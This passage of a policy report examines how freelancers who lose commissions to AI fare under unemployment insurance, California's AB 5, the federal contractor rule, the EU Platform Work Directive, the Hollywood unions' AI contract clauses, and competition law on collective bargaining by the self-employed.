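If each drawing takes about a month and the illustrator finishes one before starting the next, six commissions fill half the year. The illustrator earns about $923 in a working week, and about $692 of that counts against the $450 weekly benefit, reducing it to zero. Of the other 26 weeks, one is an unpaid waiting week and 25 pay $450 each. The total is $11,250, or 47 percent of the missing $24,000.

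If the illustrator spreads the same work over all 52 weeks, weekly earnings are $462, of which $346 counts, and the benefit is $104 a week. Over 51 weeks that comes to about $5,300, or 22 percent of the loss. Two people with identical losses would receive very different amounts because one works in bursts and the other part-time all year.

The support would also be temporary. Once last year's income drops out of the wage record, an illustrator who earns a steady $24,000 a year would qualify for only about $231 a week, and would receive none of it because the $346 in countable weekly earnings exceeds that amount. Unemployment insurance can help someone through the first year or so of a slump, but AI may have reduced the illustrator's income permanently.

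Clients would pay for the insurance, and many clients offering small commissions would together pay more than a single employer does. One employer paying a worker $48,000 would owe the maximum federal unemployment tax of $42, because the tax applies only to the first $7,000 each employer pays. Twelve clients paying $4,000 each would owe tax on the full $48,000, for a total of $288.

Social Security and Medicare taxes would raise the client's cost further. Self-employed people pay both the worker's and the employer's share, about 15 percent, according to the University of Florida's *Gig worker protection law boosted overall earnings but dropped hourly pay*. A client who became the illustrator's employer would pay half of that, roughly $300 on a $4,000 drawing. The illustrator would gain that $300 if the fee stayed the same, but the drawing would cost the client about 7.5 percent more, and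 the price of an AI image would not change.

### The case for AB 5 and the case against it

Supporters of AB 5 see misclassification as a way for businesses to shift costs onto workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, argues that misclassification affects millions of people and costs government agencies billions of dollars a year. Misclassified workers lose the minimum wage, protection against discrimination, workers' compensation, unemployment benefits and the right to organize. The institute believes the ABC test corrects misclassification by making businesses justify calling someone a contractor.

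Gonzalez, who later led the California Labor Federation, the state's main union body, also disputed the idea that freelancers benefit from having many clients. She argued that people should not need several jobs or a side business to make ends meet. A freelancer who lives on small commissions has little protection when several clients leave at once, as happened to the illustrator in the example.

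Many freelancers objected to AB 5 because they had chosen this kind of work. Someone who likes having several clients may turn down a job with one of them, and a client who needs four drawings a year doesn't have enough work for an employee. Copyright gives illustrators another reason to stay independent. Under US law, an employer normally owns what an employee creates as part of the job, but a freelancer can keep the rights to a picture and license it again.

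The two sides also disagree about how common misclassification is. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Codifying the New Jersey ABC Test*, say that random state audits find only 1 to 4 percent of workers misclassified, and conclude that 95 to 99 percent of contractor relationships are legitimate. That does not follow if the audits measured misclassification as a share of all workers, as the wording suggests. Contractors are only about 7.4 percent of the US workforce by the official count, so 2 percent of all workers could be more than a quarter of contractors.

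The US Department of Labor has cited a review by the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, which estimated that 10 to 30 percent of employers misclassify workers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, warns that policies based on an overstated problem could cause genuine contractors to lose work. An estimate that counts employers can't be compared directly with one that counts workers. If a fifth of companies each misclassified one worker in ten, only about 2 percent of workers would be misclassified.

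### What happened to employment after AB 5

Palagashvili and colleagues, most of them at the Mercatus Center, tried to measure AB 5's effect on jobs. They used a monthly government household survey from January 2011 to September 2023 to compare California with 15 other states and the District of Columbia before and after the law passed in September 2019. Those states and the District had kept a looser test throughout.

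In the occupations that AB 5 covered, self-employment fell by 10.5 percent relative to the comparison states, and total employment fell by 4.4 percent. Payroll employment fell by an estimated 1.7 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. It would have risen if businesses had simply turned contractors into employees. Palagashvili and colleagues conclude that the law probably destroyed some work without creating jobs to replace it.

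These figures are weak evidence about the freelancers in this report, because the study leaves out the exempt occupations, including writers, translators and illustrators. It also counts people by their main source of income and includes self-employed small-business owners as well as contractors.

The paper warns against reading its results as proof of cause and effect. The main assumption of this kind of study is that California and the comparison states followed the same trend before the law, and they did not do so consistently. The survey was also not designed to track single occupations in single states.

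The pattern across occupations is another reason for doubt. The paper divides occupations into four groups by how common self-employment was in 2018. AB 5 should have mattered most in the group where it was most common.

| Self-employment in the occupation before AB 5 | Change in self-employment | Change in payroll jobs | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
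| Second quarter | −6.7% | −11.5% | −10.6% |
| Third quarter | −27.9% | −5.6% | −7.3% |
| Highest quarter | −17.7% | +10.2% | No clear change |

In the highest group, self-employment fell, payroll jobs rose and total employment barely moved, which is roughly what the law's supporters wanted. The biggest loss of payroll jobs came in the second group, which had relatively few contractors to reclassify, so something other than AB 5 may have hurt those occupations in California. The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, although the paper reports that its main results hold when the pandemic's first two years are excluded.

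Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, similarly criticized the overall result, arguing that even if companies stopped using contractors, "there's just really no story where traditional employment would fall". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Study Finds that Outlawing Work Reduces Employment*, which opposes AB 5, replied that companies that lost contractors may have done less business and so needed fewer employees.

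That could happen, but the effect would have to be large. Self-employed people make up about 9 percent of workers in the study's data, so a 10.5 percent drop among them would reduce total employment by only about 0.9 percent. Most of the 4.4 percent drop in total employment would have to come from payroll jobs, where the study found no clear change. The drop in self-employment therefore seems more believable than the drop in total employment.

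Later Mercatus research covers more states but is also hard to interpret. In a comment opposing a proposed New Jersey rule, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin looked at nine states with ABC tests between 1990 and 2024 and reported that the tests reduced self-employment by 6.43 percent, payroll employment by 4.73 percent and total employment by 4.79 percent. In an earlier presentation, Palagashvili (2024) reported that self-employment fell 4 to 9 percent in the first two years, with no statistically significant long-run effect. The later analysis found a sharp initial drop, a slight and brief rebound, and then a prolonged decline. Such a large change between versions suggests that the long-run estimate depends heavily on the method.

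*When Gig Workers No Longer Gig*, a study of the online marketplace Upwork by Lin and co-authors, found a very different effect. It used nearly 400,000 monthly records from about 41,000 freelancers to compare those in California with those in other states before and after California began enforcing AB 5. Californians' monthly earnings rose by about 8 percent relative to the others', but their hourly pay fell by 1.6 percent, so the gain came entirely from working longer hours.

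Lin and co-authors suggest that clients lowered hourly pay to offset the higher cost of hiring, and that freelancers worked more to qualify for benefits and maintain their income. Palagashvili and colleagues question whether Upwork data can show the law's effect, because a client there may be in a different state from the freelancer and it is unclear which workers AB 5 covered. If few clients treated Upwork freelancers as employees, the freelancers may have worked more for some other reason. The result is evidence against the idea that clients everywhere stopped hiring Californians, but it is weak evidence that employee status raised anyone's income.

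Neither line of research looks separately at illustrators or translators in the months when the ABC test applied to them most strictly. The best evidence on creative freelancers is still the reports that clients like Vox Media dropped them, and the legislature's decision to exempt them within a year.

### The new federal rule

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction from California. In *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the U.S. Department of Labor announced a final rule on November 19, 2026 on who counts as an employee under the main federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The same analysis will apply to federal family and medical leave and to protections for migrant and seasonal farm workers. The rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, according to Michael Best.

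The rule uses the economic reality test and gives most weight to two "core" factors, the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. A worker who chooses projects, sets a schedule and can work for competitors looks like a contractor. So does one who can gain or lose money by investing in equipment or hiring helpers. Someone who can earn more only by working longer or faster looks like an employee. The rule also considers the skill required, the permanence of the relationship and how far the work is part of the company's production, but the core factors generally outweigh these. Actual practice matters more than the wording of a contract.

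The rule the Department of Labor proposed in February 2026 is the third federal rule on employee status in six years. The first Trump administration issued a similar one in January 2021, and the Biden administration replaced it in 2024 with a version that made contractor status harder to establish. In May 2025 the department told its staff to stop enforcing the 2024 rule, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Labor proposes new rule* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this history a "regulatory seesaw". Michael Best's attorneys expect that the rules may keep changing with each administration, so a freelancer who gains employee status under one may lose it under the next.

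Business groups welcomed the new rule. Marc Freedman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said it would let companies hire contractors with confidence and help sole proprietors stay in business. Worker advocates had opposed the proposal. The National Employment Law Project argued in *NELP Slams Trump DOL’s Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) that the department's approach contradicted the laws it was meant to interpret. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) warned that misclassified workers would lose sick pay and family leave and have to pay all of their Social Security and Medicare contributions themselves.

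The proposal had also raised the possibility of ending the analysis if control pointed to employment, without considering the other factors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules*. If control pointed to contractor status, the analysis could continue.

For lost commissions, the rule's limits matter more than the factors it uses to classify workers. It does not override state or local law, so California will keep using the ABC test for its own wage rules and unemployment insurance. It also does not change how federal tax law classifies workers. The illustrator in the example would be a contractor under the new federal rule and probably under the old one.

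### Contractors who train AI

Some contractors now work for AI companies, labeling data, writing sample answers or rating a chatbot's replies. Since late 2024, several have filed lawsuits in California against Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI developers. They allege that the companies misclassified them and owe them wages or benefits. In May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into whether Scale AI complied with federal wage law.

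These workers have a much stronger claim under the ABC test than the illustrator in the example. A company that sells training data can hardly argue that producing it is outside its usual business. If the company also assigns tasks, sets the pay and tracks the time workers spend, it will struggle to show that they are free from its control. The exemption for illustrators would do little to help the company, because a person who accepts tasks at a fixed rate cannot negotiate the price.

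Suppose the example illustrator spent three months rating AI pictures for such a company to make up for lost commissions. A court that found the illustrator had been misclassified could award the difference between what the company paid and the minimum wage, and perhaps overtime and penalties. The illustrator would also have a wage record, which could support a claim for unemployment benefits when the project ended. But the award would only pay for work already done. It would not replace the income from the six drawings that other clients no longer want, or oblige the company to start another project.

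### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted a narrower form of reclassification in 2024. Its Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to introduce a legal presumption of employment for people who work through digital labor platforms. The presumption applies when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and a platform that disagrees must prove that the worker is self-employed. Like the ABC test, the directive puts the burden of proof on the company, but each country decides which facts show control under its own law and practice.

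The directive applies only to platforms that organize people's work for payment at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. A food-delivery app that assigns orders and deactivates slow couriers fits this description, but a magazine that emails an illustrator to ask for a drawing does not, however much the illustrator depends on the magazine.

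A freelancer who finds clients on an online marketplace is harder to classify. If the site only lists people's profiles and lets clients contact them, it does not organize their work. If it also allocates jobs, sets prices and penalizes people who turn work down, a court might decide that the site is their employer. The clients would still not be employers, and they could stop buying through the site at any time.

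The directive gives some rights to platform workers who remain self-employed. They can get explanations of certain automated decisions, such as account suspensions, and ask a person to review them. This might help an illustrator who stopped getting jobs because of a ranking algorithm, but it would not help one whose clients had switched to AI.

### Freelancers with one steady client

Reclassification is much more useful to a freelancer who works like an employee. Another illustrator in California might also have earned $48,000 last year, all of it from one video-game studio. The studio expects this illustrator at its office four days a week, gives daily instructions and sets the pay. If the studio replaces the illustrator with an image generator, they lose their whole income at once.

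The studio could not use the exemption for illustrators, because the illustrator works mainly on its premises and cannot negotiate the rate. It would also fail all three conditions of the ABC test, since it controls the work, sells products full of artwork and hired someone with no independent business. As an employee, the illustrator could claim up to $11,700 in unemployment benefits, nearly a quarter of the lost income. If the studio is large enough, the illustrator's dismissal would also count towards the number that requires advance notice of a mass layoff. The illustrator could also join a union and bargain over the use of AI, as Hollywood writers and actors have done.

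This illustrator might not have to pay a lawyer to establish any of this. Palagashvili and colleagues report that California's Labor Commissioner enforced AB 5 strictly, and public enforcement matters to someone who has just lost their only income. A freelancer with many small clients would have a separate dispute with each, often over $4,000 or less.

Even if the studio illustrator is an employee, the job can still disappear. An employer in the United States can usually replace an employee with AI as long as it follows the rules on notice and any contract. If the studio knows it will owe payroll taxes and notice, it may switch to AI sooner or hire an artist in another country. The example illustrator is in an even weaker position, because most of the twelve clients would never have been employers, and the six who left had already received all the work they had agreed to buy.

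## The Hollywood writers' and actors' contracts

Film and television writers and actors move from project to project much as freelancers do, but US labor law treats them as employees of the companies that hire them. Their unions can therefore bargain with all the major studios at once and call strikes. The unions negotiated detailed rules on AI in 2023 and again in 2026. The rules mostly set what a studio must pay, and whose permission it needs, when it uses AI in place of a person, and few require a studio to hire anyone.

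### Project workers who have an employer

A screenwriter might spend ten weeks on a police drama for one studio, go three months without work and then rewrite a comedy for another. Each studio directs the work much more closely than the example illustrator's clients do. It orders the script, asks for changes and usually owns the copyright from the start. Actors work at the times and places a production sets. Because these writers and actors are employees, their unions can negotiate minimum pay without the antitrust risk that freelancers would face.

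The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. The major studios negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, as SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) explains. An actor who works for five studios in a year has the same minimum terms at each, even if none of them provides most of the actor's income.

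The writers' and actors' unions both went on strike in 2023, the actors for 118 days, and AI was one of the main disputes. The 2026 talks were calmer. Writers approved their new contract on April 24 (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), and actors ratified theirs on June 4. The actors' vote was 91.42 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*), so fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2 percent voted no.

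The new contracts last four years instead of the usual three, until May 2030 for writers and June 2030 for actors. The studios proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The writers' negotiators accepted it in return for more money for their health fund, as WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains.

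### Pay and benefits across many productions

The contracts set minimum fees for each kind of work, and writers and actors can negotiate for more. The minimum for writing a one-hour network drama episode was $46,759 in mid-2025, so a single script paid almost as much as the illustrator earned all last year. Most writers' minimums rise by 1.5 percent in the first year of the new contract and 3 percent in each of the next three, or about 10.9 percent in total. Actors' minimums rise by 3 percent four times, or about 12.6 percent. After the 2023 strike, actors won larger raises of 7, 4 and 3.5 percent.

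Writers and actors also receive residuals, which are payments for reuse of their work. The minimum residual for a one-hour episode on Netflix, Amazon or Disney+ is $89,370 over three years at the first year's rates, according to the WGA summary of the 2026 contract. Residuals can arrive while a writer is between jobs, which softens a sudden loss of work. But they come from past productions, so they will eventually shrink if the writer stops getting hired.

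Health and pension contributions work for writers with many employers because each company pays a percentage of the writer's earnings into the same industry funds, which track the total. The health contribution rose from 13 to 16.25 percent in 2026 and will reach 16.75 percent in 2027. If the example illustrator's clients paid at the 2026 rate, each $4,000 commission would add $650 to the health fund.

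Losing work can also mean losing health cover. Writers qualify by earning at least the minimum fee for one network drama script. The illustrator's $48,000 last year would have been enough, but this year's $24,000 would not. From July 2027 the threshold will be $53,773, so even last year's income would fall short.

The fund does offer some protection between jobs. Writers collect points in good years and can use them for coverage in bad ones. Under the old rules, a writer earning $130,000 a year got two points annually and after five years had enough for an extra year of coverage. Starting in 2027, writers will need to earn $200,000 a year to get even one point.

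The WGA agreed to these cuts because the fund was running short as health costs rose and jobs disappeared. A writer had to earn nearly $190,000 in a year to generate contributions that covered the average cost of care, so the fund relied on high earners to subsidize everyone else. The 2026 contract should bring in at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. A benefit fund financed by a share of pay can cope with a few members losing work, but job losses across the whole trade put it under strain.

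### Paying a writer who revises an AI draft

The writers' 2023 rules on AI are still in force, and their full text is in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). Because AI is not a person, it cannot be a "writer" under the contract, and its output is not "literary material", the term for writing that earns guild pay and credit.

The definition matters most when a studio generates a draft and hires someone to fix it. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) points out that revision pays much less than original writing, so a studio could otherwise have used AI for the first draft and paid a person only to revise it. Under the contract, the first person to rewrite an AI screenplay must receive at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra payment for writers who start without assigned material. That writer can also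 get the credit. The studio may pay the ordinary rewrite rate to a second writer who later revises the script.

This rule would help the illustrator described earlier, whose client offers $1,500 to repair an AI picture instead of $4,000 for a new drawing. If illustrators had the same protection, the client would owe the full $4,000, even if the AI picture saved time.

The rule covers only AI text that nobody has previously published or used, but companies promise not to publish such text just to get around it. If a company gives a writer material that came from AI, it must say so. A writer may use AI with the company's consent, but the company cannot make a writer use a program like ChatGPT to write a script. It can require software for other purposes, such as checking for plagiarism.

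The AI article in the 2023 writers' contract is weaker than the guild's short summary of the deal, where the line that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material" sounds like a ban on replacing writers. The article doesn't promise that a writer will be hired for every script, and AI text falls outside the category of work that the contract protects. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labor-relations newsletter LRI Online, argues that the contract's AI article protects studios as much as writers. For example, a studio can refuse to let a writer use AI if doing so might weaken the copyright in a script.

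Some older rules do more to preserve jobs, although they were not written to limit AI. On certain series, a company must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer in charge. The 2026 contract extends this to more streaming and pay-television shows. It also guarantees more screenwriters a second round of paid work after a first draft. Since AI does not count as a writer, a company presumably can't give this work to software. The rules apply only once a company has decided to make the show or hire the screenwriter.

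The 2026 contract adds one requirement about AI. A company paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing and discuss the license if the guild asks. According to WGA's *2026 MBA MOA*, these talks cover payment to writers, "if any". The duty applies only when the company licenses scripts to an outside firm for a system available to the public, so a studio that trained its own private model would not have to tell the guild under this clause.

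### Digital replicas and synthetic actors

AI can replace an actor in two ways. A digital replica copies a particular person's voice or appearance, while a synthetic performer looks like a person but isn't recognizable as any real one. The actors' contracts give much stronger protection against misuse of replicas than against synthetic performers, because a replica copies a real performer who can refuse permission or demand payment.

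Under the 2023 contract, a producer must normally give 48 hours' notice and get consent before scanning a performer. The producer also needs consent to use the replica in new scenes, unless the result stays substantially as recorded or scripted. If the replica does work the performer would have done in person, the producer must estimate how many days that work would have taken and pay the performer for them.

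If a producer hires an actor for one day and uses a digital replica for scenes that would have taken four more, the producer owes the actor four extra days' pay, and residuals as if the actor had performed the scenes. No extra pay is due if the actor's original fee would have covered those days. To use the replica in an unrelated film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate a separate fee of at least the daily minimum. These terms come from SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*.

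The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the 2026 contract closes several gaps. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary film footage, without scanning anyone, so the contract extends the same protections to those replicas. A producer who uses a replica made elsewhere, for instance by the actor, must pay at least the daily minimum and any residuals due. For films and shows that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

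Another new clause protects the actors' bargaining power. During a strike, a producer may not use a performer's replica if that use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this clause, studios might keep filming with replicas of striking performers.

Synthetic performers are harder to regulate because there is no individual whose consent a producer needs. The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", when they used one in a human role that an actor would have played. The 2026 contract goes further by having producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in such a role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, even compared with a replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks this commitment, the union can seek damages higher than an actor's pay for the role.

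| Clause | Consent | Payment | Notice | Does it require human work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an AI draft (writers, 2023) | No | Full minimum for a first writer | To the writer | No |
| Using AI to write (writers, 2023) | From the writer and the company | No change | No | No, but writers can refuse to use AI |
| Licensing scripts for AI training (writers, 2026) | No | Only if negotiated | To the guild | No |
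| Replica of a hired actor (actors, 2023) | For most new uses | For the days replaced, with exceptions | Usually 48 hours before a scan | No |
| Replica made elsewhere (actors, 2026) | Yes | Daily minimum and residuals | No | No |
| Replica during a strike (actors, 2026) | Use barred where the actor could refuse | Not applicable | No | Yes, while the strike lasts |
| Synthetic performer (actors, 2023) | No | Only if negotiated | To the union | No |
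| Synthetic performer (actors, 2026) | No | Negotiated, with possible damages | To the union | Yes, unless the synthetic adds significant value |

### A charge on AI performers

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for a simpler rule in 2026, under which a production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund what it would have paid an actor. People in the industry called it the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. According to two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider the idea because they were not yet using synthetic actors and did not want to set terms for a hypothetical.

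The union did get a charge for using synthetic performers in its 2025 contract for commercials. According to DLA Piper (2025), when a synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human in a leading on-camera role, the producer owes 1.5 session fees, the standard payment for a day's work on a commercial. The producer also owes pension and health contributions and some of the fees that a human would have earned when the commercial aired. A synthetic performer can therefore cost more in fees than a person. In SAG-AFTRA's *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information*, the union told members that it had removed the economic advantage of using synthetics.

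Voice actors in animation have weaker but broader protection against replacement than the 2023 rule gives actors in live-action films. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement*, producers must notify the union and bargain whenever a synthetic voice replaces an actor, even if the character is not human, such as a cartoon dog. Lang (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that a new four-year animation deal keeps the voice actors' provisions and adds the AI terms from the 2026 live-action contract. Members ratified the deal in late October, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

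Video game performers had to strike for similar rules. They stopped work in July 2024, mainly over AI, and the dispute lasted nearly a year. The resulting agreement requires consent and payment for digital replicas of performers' voices and bodies. FKKS's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that these rules do not apply to older software for tasks such as character animation, or to routine changes like noise reduction and pitch adjustment. The agreement does not protect the illustrators who draw a game's characters and scenery.

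### Work since the 2023 strikes

Writing jobs have become scarcer under these contracts. The WGA attributes the strain on its health fund partly to an "industry contraction" that reduced the number of jobs and left more writers relying on saved points for health coverage. The contracts could not prevent this because their minimum pay and AI rules apply only to productions that go ahead.

AI is probably not the main cause of the job losses so far. Synthetic actors can hardly explain acting jobs lost before spring 2026 if they were still hypothetical for the major studios then. Replicas and AI writing tools may have taken some work, but other causes are easier to identify. The strikes stopped many productions for months in 2023, and streaming companies have cut back after years of rapid growth.

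Writers can also lose work when studios merge. In July 2026 the WGA sued to stop Paramount's $111 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which would reduce the number of major film companies from five to four. In its complaint, the WGA predicted that the merged company would make fewer productions and pay writers less, according to Techdirt's *writers guild*. Twelve states had also sued, but they settled with Paramount in September (Brett 2026, *Writers Guild of America admit Attorneys General Left Them Out to Dry*). The AI clauses help a writer who loses work because of a merger no more than they help one whose show is cancelled.

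The AI clauses have a short and mostly private record. The rules on synthetic performers had little chance to be tested if the studios were not using any. Both unions can ask each company to meet at least twice a year about its use of AI, but confidentiality agreements cover those meetings. Disputes under the actors' 2023 AI terms go to arbitration, where the only remedy is money. An arbitrator can make a producer pay for misusing a replica, but cannot order the producer to remove the scene or hire the actor.

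Enforcement is still much easier for the unions than for a freelancer acting alone. The unions have contract departments and legal staff, and the studios help pay for audits of residuals. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks members to report any AI material they receive at work. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript would give the company a written version of their idea for free.

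### Whether the terms discourage replacement

The unions argue that studios want AI mainly because it is cheaper, so rules that remove the savings will protect jobs. This argument is strongest for commercials, where a synthetic performer can cost more in fees than a human, and for rewrites of AI scripts, where the studio owes the full fee anyway. It also holds for digital replicas when the producer has to pay for every day the actor would have worked.

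The argument is weaker for synthetic actors in films. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration over a single use to take about a month. Producers would have to fit that delay into their shooting schedules and accept the risk of damages. He believes this uncertainty will itself deter them. But the contract does not define "significant additional value", and a producer who won one case might find the next much easier.

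Critics on the left think the unions settled for too little. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the 2026 contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union leaders, though the site is openly hostile to established unions and members approved the contracts by a large majority. A more moderate criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that most of the AI clauses set a price for replacing people, and a studio that saves enough in other ways can pay it. A synthetic actor does not need a trailer, a flight or a reshoot schedule, so it may cost less than a human actor even if the studio has to pay the same fee.

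The four-year term adds to this risk because synthetic actors may be far better and cheaper by 2030, and the unions cannot easily reopen the main terms before then. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in the vague wording, because the two sides can work out the rules on real projects and make them more precise in the next contract. That depends on producers giving notice of what they are doing, and on the union having enough power in each negotiation to win concessions for its members.

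The clauses seem useful for people who still get hired. They stop a studio from digitally copying an actor for free or cutting a writer's fee because AI wrote the first draft. Their value to everyone else is uncertain, and they offer much less to a writer whose studio orders fewer scripts.

### What such a contract would do for the illustrator

If all the illustrator's clients had to pay a minimum fee of $4,400, 10 percent above the current $4,000, the six remaining commissions would bring in $2,400 more in total. That would replace a tenth of the missing $24,000. If one of the six clients switched to AI because of the higher price, the other five would pay a total of $22,000, which is $2,000 less than the illustrator would earn without the minimum.

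Benefit contributions at the writers' standard rates, 16.25 percent for health and 11.25 percent for pensions, would cost a client another $1,100 on a $4,000 drawing, and none of that money would replace lost income.

A charge modeled on the commercials contract would address the cause of the loss more directly. A client who used an AI picture instead of a drawing would owe 1.5 times the normal fee, or $6,000, so switching would save no money. Some of the six lost clients might come back. Others might buy a stock photograph or use no picture at all, and the illustrator would gain nothing from them unless the charges went into a fund for people who had lost work.

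The harder problem is getting clients to sign. Studios accept union terms because they need a large, skilled cast and crew for every production, and a strike can stop all of them from working. But if illustrators refused to draw for a brewery that wants one label a year, the brewery could use the AI image it was already considering.

### Who the contracts leave out

Many people in film and television also work outside these protections. Companies that have not signed the contracts can set their own terms. Even companies that have signed can negotiate what they pay for vertical dramas, which are very short episodes made for phones. If the major studios start producing these on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA may ask for talks, but if those fail, it can only publish advice for people negotiating alone. The film contract also excludes people whose movements a studio records only as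 reference or data for animation, work that could help build digital characters.

Unions can add new groups of workers when the studios agree. In 2026 the studios recognized SAG-AFTRA as the representative of choreographers for the first time. Choreographers still negotiate their own rates, but producers now make pension and health contributions for them. A similar arrangement could help illustrators, since it provides benefits without setting the price of a drawing. But choreographers gained it from an association of studios that was already bargaining with a union. The illustrator's twelve clients have no association and no duty to negotiate with anyone.

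## Collective bargaining by the self-employed: Europe's exemption and the US antitrust bar

Hollywood writers and actors can negotiate minimum pay together because the law treats them as employees. Freelancers who do the same may break competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which bans competing businesses from agreeing on prices. If the example illustrator and a hundred others agreed to refuse any commission below $4,000, a regulator could treat the agreement as price-fixing.

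Ireland lifted the antitrust bar on collective bargaining for self-employed workers in three trades in 2017, and the European Commission did so for many more freelancers in 2022. US law on the question is unsettled. Permission to bargain is not enough on its own, because clients in most places can still refuse to negotiate, and those who sign an agreement can order less work.

### An Irish fee list treated as price fixing

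In 2002 the union Irish Actors' Equity and the trade association of Irish advertising agencies agreed on minimum fees for actors in commercials. The minimum for the first year's use of a radio voice-over was €140 for RTÉ and 2FM, €51 for Today FM and €37 for FM 104, or €228 for all of them. Agencies had to pay within 30 days of the end of the month of recording. The two sides had made similar agreements for at least 15 years.

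Ireland's Competition Authority (2004) decided that the actors' union Equity and the agencies were fixing prices when they set actors' fees. The actors worked for several agencies, could turn jobs down and generally got no holiday pay, so the regulator classed most of them as independent contractors. In its view, that made each actor a business and made Equity, when it acted for them, a trade association. Equity replied that the fees were only suggestions, but the regulator found that agencies and actors used them. Both sides promised to stop fixing fees for self-employed actors, though Equity could still bargain for employed ones.

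The regulator feared that pharmacists, publicans and barristers would otherwise escape the law by calling their associations unions. That worry is reasonable, but a pharmacist sells to individual customers, whereas the voice-over actors faced an association whose roughly 44 members accounted for about 95 percent of the country's advertising agency spending.

In Britain too, the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, got several music and photography associations to remove minimum-fee guidelines from their websites, according to Mondaq's *Competition Law and the Cultural Industries*.

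### The Dutch orchestra musicians

The leading European case concerns musicians who stand in for members of Dutch orchestras, some as employees and others as self-employed workers. Collective agreements from 2006 and 2007 required orchestras to pay self-employed substitutes at least the employed substitutes' fee plus 16 percent. The higher fee allowed self-employed musicians to pay into a pension.

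In December 2007 the Dutch competition authority announced that such minimum fees were not exempt from competition law. The orchestras' association and one of the two unions then ended the agreement and refused to sign a new one that set minimum fees for the self-employed. The other union, FNV, sued the Dutch state, and an appeal court in The Hague referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

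The European Court of Justice decided in *Albany* (1999) that collective agreements between employers and employees fall outside the ban on price fixing. In *FNV Kunsten Informatie en Media v Staat der Nederlanden* (2014), it refused to extend this exemption to people who are genuinely self-employed. It held that a union negotiating for them acts as an association of businesses.

The court made an exception for the "false self-employed", people in a situation comparable to that of employees. Such a person follows the client's directions on the time, place and content of the work, shares none of the client's commercial risks, and forms part of the client's business while the relationship lasts. Someone classed as self-employed for tax purposes can still qualify. The court left it to the Dutch judges to decide whether the substitute musicians had more freedom than employed musicians over how,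 when and where they worked.

A substitute violinist has a good case under this test, since the orchestra decides when to rehearse and what to play. The exception would not apply to the illustrator in the example, who works at home, sets their own hours and has twelve clients. Freelancers in doubtful cases also remain at risk, because they can't be certain they are false self-employed until a court or public authority decides.

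### Three trades in Ireland

Irish unions fought the 2004 decision for more than a decade. In 2016 the Irish Congress of Trade Unions complained to the European Committee of Social Rights, a Council of Europe body. The Congress argued that the ban on agreements for voice-over actors, freelance journalists and some musicians violated these workers' right to bargain (Council of Europe, 2018).

Before the committee ruled, the Irish parliament passed the *Competition (Amendment) Act 2017*, which exempts collective bargaining by voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists from the ban on price fixing. Workers in these trades do not have to prove that they depend on a client. CGLJ's *European Social Rights Committee Addresses Self-Employed Workers’ Collective Bargaining Rights* reports that the committee found the earlier law had effectively banned them from bargaining collectively.

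Illustrators and translators are not on the list. A trade union can apply to the minister to add a group, but must show that the group's members are either false self-employed or "fully dependent", meaning they get their main income from no more than two clients. The example illustrator would fail both tests. The union must also show that adding the group would have "no or minimal economic effect" on its market. This condition is odd because a fee floor that noticeably raised anyone's pay would have an economic effect.

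The act allows bargaining but does not require clients to take part. It also does not require the parties to register or publish their agreements, so it is unclear whether voice-over actors ever got back a fee list like the one they lost.

### The European Commission's conditions

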